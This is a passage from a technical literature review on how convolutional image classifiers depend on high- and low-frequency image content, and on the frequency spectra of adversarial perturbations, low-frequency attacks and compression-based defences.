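Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, made this idea an explicit hypothesis. They split each image into low-frequency and high-frequency parts, and assumed that people can see only the low-frequency part while a network can use both. If the high-frequency part also correlates with the label, training will lead the network to use it. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from overfitting, in which a network learns quirks of individual training images. Detail that people can't see is still real information if it also predicts the label in new images.

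Wang and colleagues illustrate this with eight test images from CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 classified each one correctly from the whole image and from its high-frequency part alone, but not from its low-frequency part. To a person, the low-frequency part looked almost the same as the original. The cut-off between the two parts was 12 cycles per image, or 0.375 cycles per pixel. Because they selected these images, the examples show that this can happen but not how often.

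In a more systematic test, they trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies of each image and tested them on complete images. Networks trained on low frequencies reached 61.7 per cent accuracy with a cut-off of 4 cycles per image and 77.1 per cent with a cut-off of 16. Networks trained on the frequencies above 4 cycles reached only 20.0 per cent, and those trained with higher cut-offs reached between 9 and 13 per cent, which is about chance for ten classes.

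The result from Wang and colleagues is weak evidence of how much label information the high frequencies contain, because their networks were tested on complete photographs. These had strong low-frequency content that the networks had never encountered in training, so the networks could have failed even if they had learned useful fine detail. Yin and colleagues, who got 50 per cent from high frequencies, filtered the test images in the same way as the training images, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

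### How much ordinary networks rely on fine detail

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, measured reliance by training and testing networks on different versions of the same images. They chose filters that leave the objects easy for a person to recognise. For CIFAR-10, a low-pass filter removed every wave above 11 cycles per image, or 0.34 cycles per pixel. A random filter removed about a tenth of the waves from across the whole spectrum, using the same selection for every image. The table gives the percentage error rates of a 200-layer ResNet.

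| Training images | Tested on ordinary images | Tested on low-pass images | Tested on randomly filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
| Low-pass | 6.4 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5 | 34.2 | 5.9 |
| All three kinds | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

The network trained on low-pass images was only about one percentage point less accurate on ordinary photographs than the network trained on ordinary ones, so the finest detail adds little accuracy. But the network trained on ordinary images had come to rely on that detail, and its error more than quadrupled when the detail was missing. Since the architecture was the same in every row, the difference between the networks comes from the training images.

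Making the network deeper hardly helped. On low-pass images, the ordinary network's error rose by 20.2 points with 92 layers and by 18.2 points with 200. On SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, a much harsher filter (a cut-off of 0.13 cycles per pixel) raised the error only from 1.9 to 8.3 per cent. This fits the earlier finding that networks trained on SVHN are mostly sensitive to low frequencies.

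Jo and Bengio conclude that networks tend to learn superficial statistics of the images instead of abstract concepts. Their results show that accuracy depends on statistics a person would ignore. Their stronger claim, that networks learn these statistics instead of abstract concepts, is doubtful. The ordinary network still classified 77 per cent of the low-pass images correctly, so it must have learned something besides the finest texture.

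Choosing the filter in advance limits such experiments to the frequencies the researchers thought of. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, let an optimisation find the important frequencies instead. They first trained a VGG11 network on greyscale images from five ImageNet classes and froze its weights. They then multiplied the strength of each wave in the image by an adjustable number. These numbers form a mask $M$, which they adjusted to minimise

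$$\sum_x e^{\left[\mathcal{L}(\bar{x})-\mathcal{L}(x)\right]^2}+\lambda\|M\|_1,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the image after masking, $\mathcal{L}$ is the network's loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The sum grows if the mask changes the loss, and $\|M\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values in the mask, pushes as many of them as possible to zero. What remains is a small set of frequencies that is enough to keep the network's performance unchanged.

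Masks for single images kept very few frequencies. The masked images looked like textures, and people could not recognise the objects in them, but the network performed as well as before. When the opposite filter removed only the frequencies that the mask had kept, people could still recognise the objects, but the network's performance fell by about 45 per cent.

Part of this mismatch between people and the network may come from the method. The optimisation fits each mask to one image and its correct label, so the choice of frequencies may help to produce the right answer. A single mask for the whole validation set avoids much of this problem, because it has to work for all 1,934 images.

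Karantzas and colleagues learned such masks for VGG11 networks trained on different versions of the same images. Training on randomly rescaled images shifted the important frequencies downwards, and training on rotated images shifted them upwards. Randomly moving the images had a mixed effect, although a calculation for a one-layer network had predicted a shift to low frequencies. Even with the architecture fixed, routine changes to the training images altered the frequencies that the network needed.

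### Two meanings of "spectral bias"

*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes image frequency, the rate at which brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, from response frequency, the rate at which a network's output changes as its input changes. Researchers often claim that networks are biased towards low frequencies, which they call "spectral bias" or the "frequency principle". This claim usually concerns response frequency, so it need not conflict with the idea that networks rely on invisible fine detail in images.

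In learning theory, spectral bias means that a network in training fits slowly varying functions before quickly varying ones. It applies even when there are no images. For example, if a network with one number as input and one as output is trained on a curve that is the sum of a broad wave and a rapid one, it will typically fit the broad wave first.

Two simple functions of an image show that the two kinds of frequency can be completely different:

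$$f(x)=\sum_{i,j}(-1)^{i+j}x(i,j),\qquad g(x)=\cos\big(1000\,m(x)\big),$$

where $m(x)$ is the average brightness of the image, between 0 and 1. The function $f$ responds only to a one-pixel checkerboard, the finest pattern an image can hold. Yet its output rises steadily as the checkerboard gets stronger, so its response frequency is as low as possible. The function $g$ depends only on average brightness, which has a spatial frequency of zero, but its output goes up and down about 159 times between a black image and a white one. A network with spectral bias should find $f$ easy to learn and $g$ hard. Spectral bias in this sense gives no reason to expect networks to ignore colour stripes or other fine patterns.

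Networks often learn low image frequencies first, but this seems to depend on the labels. Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one with the correct labels and one with shuffled labels. During training they tested both on low-pass versions of the training images, which kept only frequencies up to 4 cycles per image. After one pass through the training set, the network with correct labels classified about 40 per cent of these blurred images correctly. The network with shuffled labels hardly learned to classify them.

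Both networks had the same images and architecture, so neither can explain the difference on its own. Wang and colleagues suggest that networks learn low frequencies first because these best predict the correct labels, and that shuffling the labels removes this link. The network then has to memorise individual images, for which fine detail is as useful as broad shapes. Memorising also took 300 passes through the data instead of 100, but the difference was already visible early in training.

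A more recent thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025), connects the two kinds of frequency. It studies the Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. Luo relates this constant to the frequencies in the training images and links high-frequency signals to larger gradients. The thesis also considers architecture, using a method from game theory to measure how much each frequency band contributes to a network's performance.

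### Removing the convolutions

Tsuzuku and Sato tested the architecture explanation by making heat maps for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each unit in the first hidden layer has a separate weight for every pixel, so the design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours and has no built-in connection to waves. The network trained on the same collections of small images as their convolutional networks but was mostly insensitive to the frequencies that affected them. Tsuzuku and Sato take this as support for their argument that convolution causes the sensitivity.

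Because the training images were the same, the difference must come from the networks. But fully connected networks tend to be much less accurate on photographs. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 52 per cent for a fully connected network and 92 per cent for a ResNet-18. A network might have fewer sensitive frequencies simply because it has learned less from its training images.

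Ortega Caro and colleagues therefore looked for the part of a convolutional network that matters. They start from the idea of implicit bias. A large network can fit its training images in many ways, and its architecture influences which of these solutions it reaches. A linear network makes this easy to study, since all its layers together amount to a single weight $\beta$ for each pixel value. Earlier theory by Gunasekar and colleagues found that training a fully connected linear network favours solutions with a small value of

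$$\sum_{i,j}|\beta(i,j)|^2.$$

If the filters in the network are as wide as the image, training instead favours a small value of

$$\sum_{u,v}|\hat\beta(u,v)|^{2/L},$$

where $\hat\beta(u,v)$ is the strength of the wave $(u,v)$ in the weights and $L$ is the number of layers.

For $L=2$, the second sum adds up the strengths of the waves. The sum is 1 for a pattern of weights with all its energy in one wave of strength 1, and 2 if the same energy is spread over four waves of strength ½. Training therefore favours weights that use few frequencies, but the formula does not favour high frequencies over low ones.

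Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute the preference for high frequencies to small filters. Under the Fourier uncertainty principle, a filter that is narrow in space must respond to a wide range of frequencies. Small filters therefore respond similarly to waves of similar frequency, as in Tsuzuku and Sato's trained layers, while a filter as wide as the image can match a single wave exactly.

However, the uncertainty principle only sets a minimum on how much a small filter responds to high frequencies. Along one row, a filter with weights 1, √2 and 1 has about 5 per cent of its energy above 0.25 cycles per pixel, the lowest share possible for a filter with three weights. Three independent random weights would have 50 per cent on average. A small filter can therefore be mostly low-frequency, and stacking several such filters blurs the image even more. The principle doesn't explain why training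 would make a network use high frequencies heavily.

The experiments are stronger evidence than this argument. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained linear networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with filters between 3 and 32 pixels wide. Networks with smaller filters had a larger share of high-frequency energy in their weights, and the effect was greater in deeper networks.

They also gave each class its own random pattern, limited to a ring of low, medium or high frequencies, and added it to every training and test image of that class. Without these patterns, the linear networks classified between 35 and 41 per cent of test images correctly. The table shows their percentage accuracy with the patterns.

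| Linear network | Hidden layers | Low-frequency clue | Medium-frequency clue | High-frequency clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 | 99.8 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| Fully connected | 3 | 100 | 46.4 | 41.2 |
| Image-wide shared filters | 1 | 100 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| Image-wide shared filters | 3 | 100 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Small filters, separate weights at each position | 1 | 100 | 44.4 | 46.2 |
| Small filters, separate weights at each position | 3 | 100 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
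| Small shared filters | 1 | 100 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Small shared filters | 3 | 100 | 94.2 | 98.5 |

The clues had different strengths in the three bands, so results can only be compared within a column. Every network learned to use the low-frequency clue, but only one made full use of the other two. It had three layers of small filters with shared weights, as in an ordinary convolutional network. Networks with small filters but separate weights at each position did much worse, as did networks with shared filters as wide as the image. The effect therefore requires small filters, shared weights and depth together.

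All these linear networks can in principle learn to use the planted clue, because this only requires a suitable weighted sum of the pixels. The differences must therefore come from how training proceeds in each architecture. The experiment is unusually good evidence for the architecture explanation, although the networks were simple and the clue was artificial.

A related test included nonlinear networks and scattered the clues over a random fifth of all frequencies. Accuracy was 98.8 per cent with small shared filters, 79.5 per cent with image-wide filters and 59.6 per cent with the fully connected network. These results extend the advantage of convolution to nonlinear networks, but the test didn't check for a preference for high frequencies.

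Vision transformers allow a comparison between more capable networks. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained several on CIFAR-10 to about 80 per cent accuracy and compared them with a ResNet-18 whose training they stopped at a similar level. Successful perturbations against the transformers had more of their energy at low frequencies than those against the ResNet-18. The transformers' step for turning image patches into lists of numbers is a kind of convolution, because it uses the same weights for every patch. Giving each patch position its own weights shifted the perturbations to still lower frequencies.

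Matching the accuracies removes the main weakness of Tsuzuku and Sato's comparison. The result may not hold for larger images, though, because the vision transformer that Krishnamachari and colleagues tested on ImageNet was sensitive to middle and high frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that changing the architecture could help against adversarial examples. But Ortega Caro and colleagues found that PGD succeeded at least 99.7 per cent of the time against every architecture they tested, so removing convolutions changed which perturbations worked but did not prevent the attack.

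### Changing the frequencies in the training images

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, kept the architecture fixed and changed the images. For each image they measured the distance to the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class. They did this separately for different frequency bands. If $F(x)$ is the predicted class and $S$ the set of perturbations made only of waves from one band, the distance is

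$$d_S(x)=\min\{\|\delta\|_2:\ \delta\in S,\ F(x+\delta)\neq F(x)\}.$$

A short distance means the network is sensitive to that band. This measure uses the best combination of waves found for each image, unlike a Fourier heat map. The waves come from the discrete cosine transform, which is closely related to the Fourier transform.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues generated artificial data points with 100 coordinates, in which a single direction separated two classes and everything else was noise. After training, the median distance to the network's decision boundary was 2.5 in the informative direction and 102 in a random set of three uninformative ones. The network had no convolutions, so it learned which direction mattered from the data alone.

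Networks trained on ImageNet and MNIST had short distances at low frequencies and long ones at high frequencies. For CIFAR-10, the distances were more even across the spectrum. Each dataset's overall pattern was similar across convolutional architectures, which suggests that the images have a strong influence.

To test this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of the frequencies in every image, so that the lowest became the highest, and trained new networks on the result. The reversal keeps all the information in a photograph, but it turns a smooth area of sky into a pattern that changes at almost every pixel. If the architecture alone determined the sensitivity, these networks should still have been most sensitive to low frequencies.

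On both ImageNet and MNIST, the short distances moved to the high frequencies and the long ones to the low frequencies. On CIFAR-10 there was little visible change, because the distances were already fairly even. The shift on ImageNet and MNIST is the clearest evidence that the sensitivity comes from the training images, since the networks had the same design and the images contained the same information.

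The new distances were not an exact mirror image of the old ones, so the architecture may have some effect. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet also fell from 76.2 to 68.1 per cent with reversed frequencies, so the architecture seems to suit ordinary photographs better. However, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues stopped this training after 68 of the planned 90 passes through the data, which may explain part of the drop. On MNIST, accuracy hardly changed.

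The reversed networks would also be useful for testing colour stripes. The previous section estimated that stripes affect a network more than independent pixel noise does if most of the network's sensitivity lies below about 0.32 cycles per pixel. A network trained on reversed ImageNet images should be most sensitive well above that frequency, so stripes should no longer affect it more than noise does. If they still did, the cause would have to be the architecture or the direction of the stripes.

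### Removing frequencies from the training images

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed all frequencies above about 0.25 cycles per pixel, horizontally or vertically, from the CIFAR-10 training images. When they trained a DenseNet-121 on these images, the distance to its decision boundary was large at every removed frequency. The network was no longer sensitive to fine detail, although it still used small convolutional filters.

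For a linear classifier that starts with all its weights at zero, this would be certain. Each training step adds multiples of the training images to the weights, so the final weights have the form

$$w=\sum_n a_n x_n.$$

If none of the images $x_n$ contains a certain wave, then neither does $w$, and adding that wave to an image doesn't change the output. This isn't guaranteed for a convolutional network, because a small filter that responds to broad waves also responds to somewhat finer ones. But the experiment shows that training can produce nearly the same result.

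A network could also lose its sensitivity after developing it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then trained it a little longer on filtered ones, and it too became insensitive to the missing frequencies. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 90.8 per cent, similar to the 89.7 per cent they got by training on filtered images from the start.

Results for three architectures show an effect of both the images and the network. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

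| Network | Trained and tested on ordinary images | Trained on ordinary, tested on low-pass images | Trained on low-pass, tested on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.4 | 61.4 | 85.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1 | 47.0 | 85.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.0 | 27.5 | 89.7 |

Training without fine detail lowered each network's accuracy by 3 to 5 points, while removing the same detail only from the test images lowered it by 28 to 66 points. As in Jo and Bengio's results, ordinary training made the networks rely on detail that adds little to the accuracy they could reach.

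The three networks relied on high-frequency information to very different degrees, even though they trained on the same images. DenseNet-121's accuracy on low-pass images was less than half of VGG-19's. Convolution alone can't explain this gap, because all three networks are convolutional and use mostly small filters. Other features of the architecture must matter too, such as depth or the connections between layers.

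### When the information is there but the network ignores it

Ortega Caro and colleagues found that convolution increased the high-frequency content of the weights and perturbations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but not on MNIST. They conclude that the sensitivity depends on the architecture and the images together. Small shared filters make a network more likely to learn fine detail, but only if the images contain useful detail.

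This conclusion seems right for the photographs, but their explanation for MNIST, that its digits contain no useful high-frequency information, is probably wrong. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed all waves below about 0.25 cycles per pixel in both directions from MNIST and trained a ResNet-18 on what was left. The network classified 98.7 per cent of the filtered test images correctly. Its distance to the boundary also increased at the low frequencies, as expected if it had switched to finer detail.

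High frequencies in MNIST therefore contain plenty of information, but networks trained on complete digits use little of it, probably because the low frequencies are already sufficient. The explanation based on training images needs qualifying, because a feature can predict the label almost perfectly and still have little influence on the trained network.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues produced a similar effect with artificial data that contained two clues, each sufficient to separate the classes. One was simple but small, while the other was large but required a complicated, alternating boundary. The large clue had a size of 20. The network almost ignored the simple clue when its size was below 0.2, but suddenly switched to using only that clue when its size was above 0.5. So whether a network uses a clue can depend on its size relative to the alternatives, which matters for photographs because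 their fine detail is usually faint.

The training procedure also affects the sensitivity. Wang and colleagues trained the same network on the same images and found that stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for adjusting the weights, led to heavier use of high frequencies than four more elaborate methods. Using smaller batches, with fewer images for each adjustment, seemed to have the same effect. So did batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the values inside a network during training, although it also increased the use of low frequencies.

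## Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

Adversarial perturbations can be high-frequency or low-frequency, depending on the network, the dataset and the attack. On CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations have far more fine detail than a photograph if the network had standard training, but are mostly low-frequency if it was adversarially trained. On ImageNet, low and middle frequencies seem to matter most even after standard training. Attackers can also choose which frequencies to use, and attacks that use only low frequencies often succeed.

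### How to measure the spectrum of an attack

To find an attack's spectrum, researchers run it on many test images and subtract each original image from its adversarial version. They then take the Fourier transform of each difference and average the strength of each wave across the images. Yin and colleagues include only the images on which the attack succeeded.

The result depends on the attack as well as the network. Many different perturbations can fool a network on the same image, and an attack returns only one of them. Yin and colleagues therefore don't consider the statistics of adversarial perturbations a well-defined subject of study. They add that this difficulty has led to many false claims about detecting adversarial examples.

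Even the choice of norm changes the spectrum. In the linear approximation, if $g$ is the gradient of the margin, the perturbations that lower the margin most within an l2 budget and an l-infinity budget are

$$\delta_2=-\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad \delta_\infty=-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

The l2 perturbation is a scaled copy of the gradient, so its spectrum has the same shape. The l-infinity perturbation keeps only the sign of each gradient value, which adds new frequencies. If the gradient were a single smooth wave, its signs would form a square wave, with about 81 per cent of the energy at the original frequency and the rest at higher odd multiples of it. An l-infinity attack can therefore produce fine detail even if the network is sensitive only to broad patterns. PGD also often starts from a random point within the budget, and any of that noise that remains adds energy at every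 frequency.

A spectrum also leaves out how the waves line up with the image and with each other, which largely determines whether a perturbation works. Two perturbations with the same spectrum can therefore have very different effects. For example, if the gradient for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 independent, normally distributed values, its signs have the same flat spectrum as random signs. But in the linear approximation, the gradient's signs change the margin about 44 times as much as random signs typically do.

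### PGD against standard and adversarially trained networks

Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations for a network with standard training had their energy spread about evenly over all frequencies, like independent pixel noise. This makes them much finer than photographs. The common description of adversarial perturbations as high-frequency is correct here only in comparison with natural images.

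An even spectrum also differs greatly from the spectrum of the colour stripes, which have all their energy in waves that form vertical stripes. On a 32-pixel-wide image, those waves would contain only about 1/32 of the energy of an evenly spread perturbation, so PGD evidently didn't rely mainly on vertical stripes to fool this network.

Perturbations for the adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies, with a spectrum resembling that of natural images. This agrees with the network's Fourier heat map, which showed much less sensitivity to high frequencies than that of a network with standard training. If fine patterns barely change the output, an attack has to use broader ones. The study's only adversarially trained network was for CIFAR-10, so the result doesn't show whether the same shift occurs with larger photographs.

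Yin and colleagues suggest that the shift might explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks often look meaningful to people. Feature visualisation, a technique for making pictures of what a network responds to, favours low frequencies to get recognisable results. Adversarial training may have a similar effect on the gradient, though Yin and colleagues don't test this.

### One-step attacks and universal perturbations

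The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a one-step attack that uses the gradient of the loss to move every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Tsuzuku and Sato measured the average spectrum of FGSM perturbations for several architectures and sets of small images. Almost all the energy was at the frequencies where the same network had been sensitive in their heat maps. These frequencies were often not the highest, and they varied with the dataset and the architecture.

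Some agreement was likely from the start, because FGSM follows the gradient, which measures sensitivity to small changes. But the heat maps used fairly strong waves, so the match suggests that a network's local gradient is a reasonable guide to which stronger patterns will affect it.

Tsuzuku and Sato took universal perturbations that other researchers had built for six ImageNet networks, and compared their spectra with those of random noise and ordinary photographs. The perturbations had relatively more energy at the low and middle frequencies, where the ImageNet heat maps also showed the greatest sensitivity. The comparison was made by eye, and most of the six networks differed from the ones in the heat maps. It is good evidence that perturbations generally have more energy at the frequencies where networks are sensitive, but it can't show that each perturbation matches the sensitivity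 of its own network.

Other researchers have reported the opposite. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, cites a study in which high frequencies dominated successful universal perturbations. The survey also lists work that found networks vulnerable at low frequencies.

### Dependence on the dataset

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that the frequencies of adversarial examples depend on the dataset, and are not inherently high or low. They attribute the belief that adversarial examples are high-frequency partly to early defences that blurred or compressed images and at first seemed to work. Most of the experiments on those defences used CIFAR-10.

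Maiya and colleagues ran PGD against ResNet-18 networks and calculated how the highest class score changes with each value of the perturbation. They then expressed these gradients as a sum of cosine patterns and averaged them over the validation images. This measures what the network responds to while under attack, which isn't quite the spectrum of the perturbation. They argue that the two are proportional, but the sign step in an l-infinity attack means they are not. They partly acknowledge this when they note that the step moves some low-frequency content to higher frequencies.

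After standard training on CIFAR-10, the strongest responses were towards the high frequencies, and adversarial training moved them towards the low ones. On ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet, the strongest responses were already at low to middle frequencies after standard training, and adversarial training only concentrated them further. The CIFAR-10 results therefore don't justify a general claim that adversarial training shifts a network from high to low frequencies.

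In a more direct test, Maiya and colleagues restricted PGD to one frequency at a time and measured the network's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks reduced accuracy the most after standard training, while low-frequency attacks did so after adversarial training. On the other two datasets, the same frequencies were the most damaging after both kinds of training, and adversarial training improved accuracy at all of them.

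The pattern was similar for VGG-16 and for attacks with an l2 budget. It also persisted in new networks trained on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images. Image size alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the contrast with CIFAR-10.

These checks cover only two convolutional architectures with ordinary training, which is too few to conclude that the dataset alone determines the frequencies of the perturbations. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) changed the network instead, and found that perturbations for a network biased towards low-frequency information were more concentrated at low frequencies than those for an ordinary network. The paper concludes that the spectrum depends on both the dataset and the model's bias. This is more plausible, since an attack calculates its perturbation from both the image and the network.

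The same paper filtered finished perturbations for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. Each part still lowered accuracy significantly on its own. So even when perturbations contain a lot of fine detail, that detail isn't the only part that lowers accuracy.

### Attacks that use only low frequencies

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) showed in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* that an attack can work without any high frequencies. They used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image $d$ pixels wide as a sum of cosine waves numbered from 0 to $d-1$ in each direction. Wave number $k$ has a frequency of $k/(2d)$ cycles per pixel. To make low-frequency noise, they gave random strengths to the waves below a chosen limit, set all the others to zero and transformed the result back into an image.

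They first tested this noise without any search, on a ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet images. At the same l2 norm, noise containing only the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction (up to about 0.06 cycles per pixel for 224-pixel images) changed the most predictions, and noise containing all frequencies changed the fewest.

Like the Square Attack's starting pattern, this noise is not optimised for the individual image, and it does better than independent pixel noise despite having hardly any fine detail. This supports the earlier estimate that stripes can be more effective than pixel noise because they have less of their energy at the finest frequencies.

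Guo and colleagues then applied the same restriction to a white-box attack, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) change in a pixel value on the 0–255 scale, calculated from their mean squared errors.

| Highest frequency allowed (cycles per pixel) | Values the attack can vary | Typical change | Success rate (per cent) |
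|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no restriction) | 150,528 | 1.3 | 100 |
| 0.06 | 2,352 | 2.1 | 100 |
| 0.03 | 588 | 3.2 | 95.5 |
| 0.016 | 147 | 3.2 | 56.0 |

When the attack could use only 1/64 of the waves, it still succeeded on every image, but its perturbations had to be about 1.6 times as large. Low-frequency adversarial examples are therefore common, although the smallest perturbations also use higher frequencies.

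A linear approximation gives a rough idea of how strongly the network reacts to these waves. Let $g_S$ be the part of the gradient made of the allowed waves. To lower the margin by an amount $m$, the smallest perturbation needs an l2 norm of

$$\frac{m}{\|g\|_2}\ \text{ without the restriction, and }\ \frac{m}{\|g_S\|_2}\ \text{ with it.}$$

A squared ratio of about 2.5 between the two norms means that the allowed waves hold about 40 per cent of the gradient's energy. This figure is probably too high, because Krishnamachari and colleagues measured the gradients of ImageNet networks and found that they peak at middle frequencies. But the allowed waves are only 1/64 of all the waves, so even a much smaller share of the energy would be disproportionately large.

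The same approximation explains why low frequencies help random search more than they help gradient attacks. Random noise spreads its energy over all the available waves. If 1/64 of the waves hold 40 per cent of the gradient's energy, noise in those waves moves the margin about five times as far as ordinary noise of the same l2 norm. An attack that can calculate the gradient already has the best direction, so restricting it to low frequencies only removes useful options.

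Guo and colleagues found that low-frequency noise clearly improved two black-box attacks. One of them, the boundary attack, uses only the predicted class. It starts from a misclassified image of random noise and moves gradually towards the original photograph, keeping a random step only if the prediction stays wrong. It needed a median of 4,020 queries with ordinary noise, and 1,128 with low-frequency noise, to reduce the typical change to 8 levels out of 255.

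The low-frequency version also used a fixed step size, which cut the queries per round from two to one and could alone account for about half of the nearly fourfold reduction. The second attack estimates the gradient from the scores of many randomly changed images and tries to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class. Its median fell from 22,389 to 12,444 queries without such a change in procedure, but the noise was only loosely low-frequency, since it could contain frequencies up to 0.25 cycles per pixel.

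### Smaller search space or lower frequencies?

Restricting an attack to low frequencies also gives it fewer values to search, which might be the real reason it improves. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this by comparing four equal-sized sets of waves. One set contained the lowest frequencies, one the middle, one the highest and one a random selection. In a typical test on images 299 pixels wide, each set had 128 × 128 waves, or 18 per cent of the total.

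The attacks used a version of PGD with momentum, which keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. The perturbation budget was 16/255, or 32/255 when the attack had to make the classifier predict a chosen class. The low-frequency set always worked better than the other three, so the gain doesn't come only from having fewer values to search.

Restricting perturbations to low frequencies improved attacks on some targets but not others. The restricted white-box attack was less successful than the ordinary one against NASNet, a network with standard training. The restriction also did not help perturbations transfer between undefended networks. This fits the linear argument, because these attacks could already follow a gradient.

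The low-frequency attack succeeded more often than the ordinary attack against an adversarially trained network when both had a single step. With ten steps and any wrong class allowed, the ordinary attack already succeeded consistently and the low-frequency attack lost its advantage. It kept its advantage at ten steps when the network had to be made to predict a chosen class.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the four best defences from a competition at NeurIPS 2017, a machine learning conference. Each defence altered the image before it reached the classifiers. One used a trained denoiser, another resized and padded the image at random, a third applied shifts and rotations, and the last used median smoothing. The researchers put each of these steps in front of the same adversarially trained network. They calculated the perturbations without the step, then tested them with it.

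Low-frequency perturbations succeeded much more often than ordinary ones against these defences. The denoiser, which had won the competition, provided no extra protection. Overall, the defended networks were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as the undefended NASNet. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences' apparent robustness relied on attacks being high-frequency. They leave open whether low-frequency perturbations are inherently harder to defend against or whether adversarial training had included too few of them.

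On CIFAR-10, restricting the frequencies only weakened the attack. The table gives the attack's success rates (in per cent) against an adversarially trained network at a budget of 8/255. The network misclassified 12.9 per cent of ordinary test images, and the success rates seem to include these errors.

| Lowest waves kept in each direction (of 32) | White-box attack | Transferred from another adversarially trained network |
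|---|---|---|
| 32 | 54.6 | 38.1 |
| 24 | 48.1 | 33.1 |
| 16 | 46.4 | 28.8 |
| 8 | 37.0 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 20.0 |

Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference from ImageNet to the small size of the images, which limits how varied their spectrum can be. But even when restricted to 16 waves in each direction, a quarter of all waves, the white-box attack still caused about four fifths of the additional errors. This is consistent with the low-frequency spectra of PGD perturbations against adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks.

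One objection is that people can see low-frequency perturbations more easily. Sharma and colleagues report that at 16/255 their low-frequency perturbations were visible, while ordinary ones were hard to notice. The low-frequency perturbations did not change what the picture appeared to show. Maiya and colleagues found that people could not see low-frequency perturbations at 4/255 on ImageNet and TinyImageNet. The objection therefore applies to large perturbations but does not rule out small low-frequency attacks.

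### Universal attacks adjusted to human vision

A single limit on pixel changes treats all frequencies alike, although people notice some much more easily than others. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, replaced it with a separate limit for each frequency, based on a model of the smallest contrast a person can detect. Their method divides the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and writes each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns. The limits, set at twice the detection threshold, range from about 6 for some fairly broad patterns to about 69 for the finest.

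They built universal perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested them on the 50,000 validation images. Using only middle frequencies worked much better than using only low or only high ones, and gave a fool ratio 0.7 points above that of an ordinary universal perturbation with a limit of 10 steps per pixel. Using middle and high frequencies together gave a fool ratio of 91.7 per cent.

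However, the three groups differed in strength and size. If a perturbation used every limit in full, its typical change would be 6.7 steps for the low group, 13.7 for the middle group and 17.9 for the high group. The middle group also contains 44 of the 64 patterns, while the others contain 10 each. The middle group's advantage over the low group may therefore come from greater strength and more freedom. Its advantage over the high group is better evidence that networks react less to the finest detail, because the high group was allowed more energy. The high group did have fewer patterns, though.

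The method uses these unequal limits because the attacker wants to avoid notice. Middle- and high-frequency patterns can be the best choice, even if a network is more sensitive to low frequencies, because they can be made much stronger before people see them.

*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) describes the success of low-frequency attacks as contradicting earlier findings that networks are more vulnerable to high frequencies. Part of this contradiction arises because papers define "low" differently. The table gives the highest frequency along a row or column that each paper counts as "low".

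| Study | What counts as "low" | Upper limit (cycles per pixel) |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, random noise that worked best | Lowest eighth in each direction | 0.06 |
| Deng and Karam | 10 of 64 block patterns | 0.19 |
| Sharma and colleagues, typical test | 128 of 299 waves in each direction | 0.21 |
| Maiya and colleagues | About half of 64 block patterns | About 0.4 |

A wave of 0.3 cycles per pixel along a row would be low-frequency for Maiya and colleagues but not for the other three. These different ranges don't explain every disagreement, but a claim about "low" or "high" frequencies means little unless it states the range it covers.

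### Why compression doesn't stop an attacker who adapts

If perturbations were mostly fine detail, removing that detail before classification would be an easy defence. JPEG compression seems well suited to this because it writes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of cosine patterns and rounds their strengths, with coarser rounding for finer patterns. Faint fine detail often rounds to zero, while the broad content of the picture remains.

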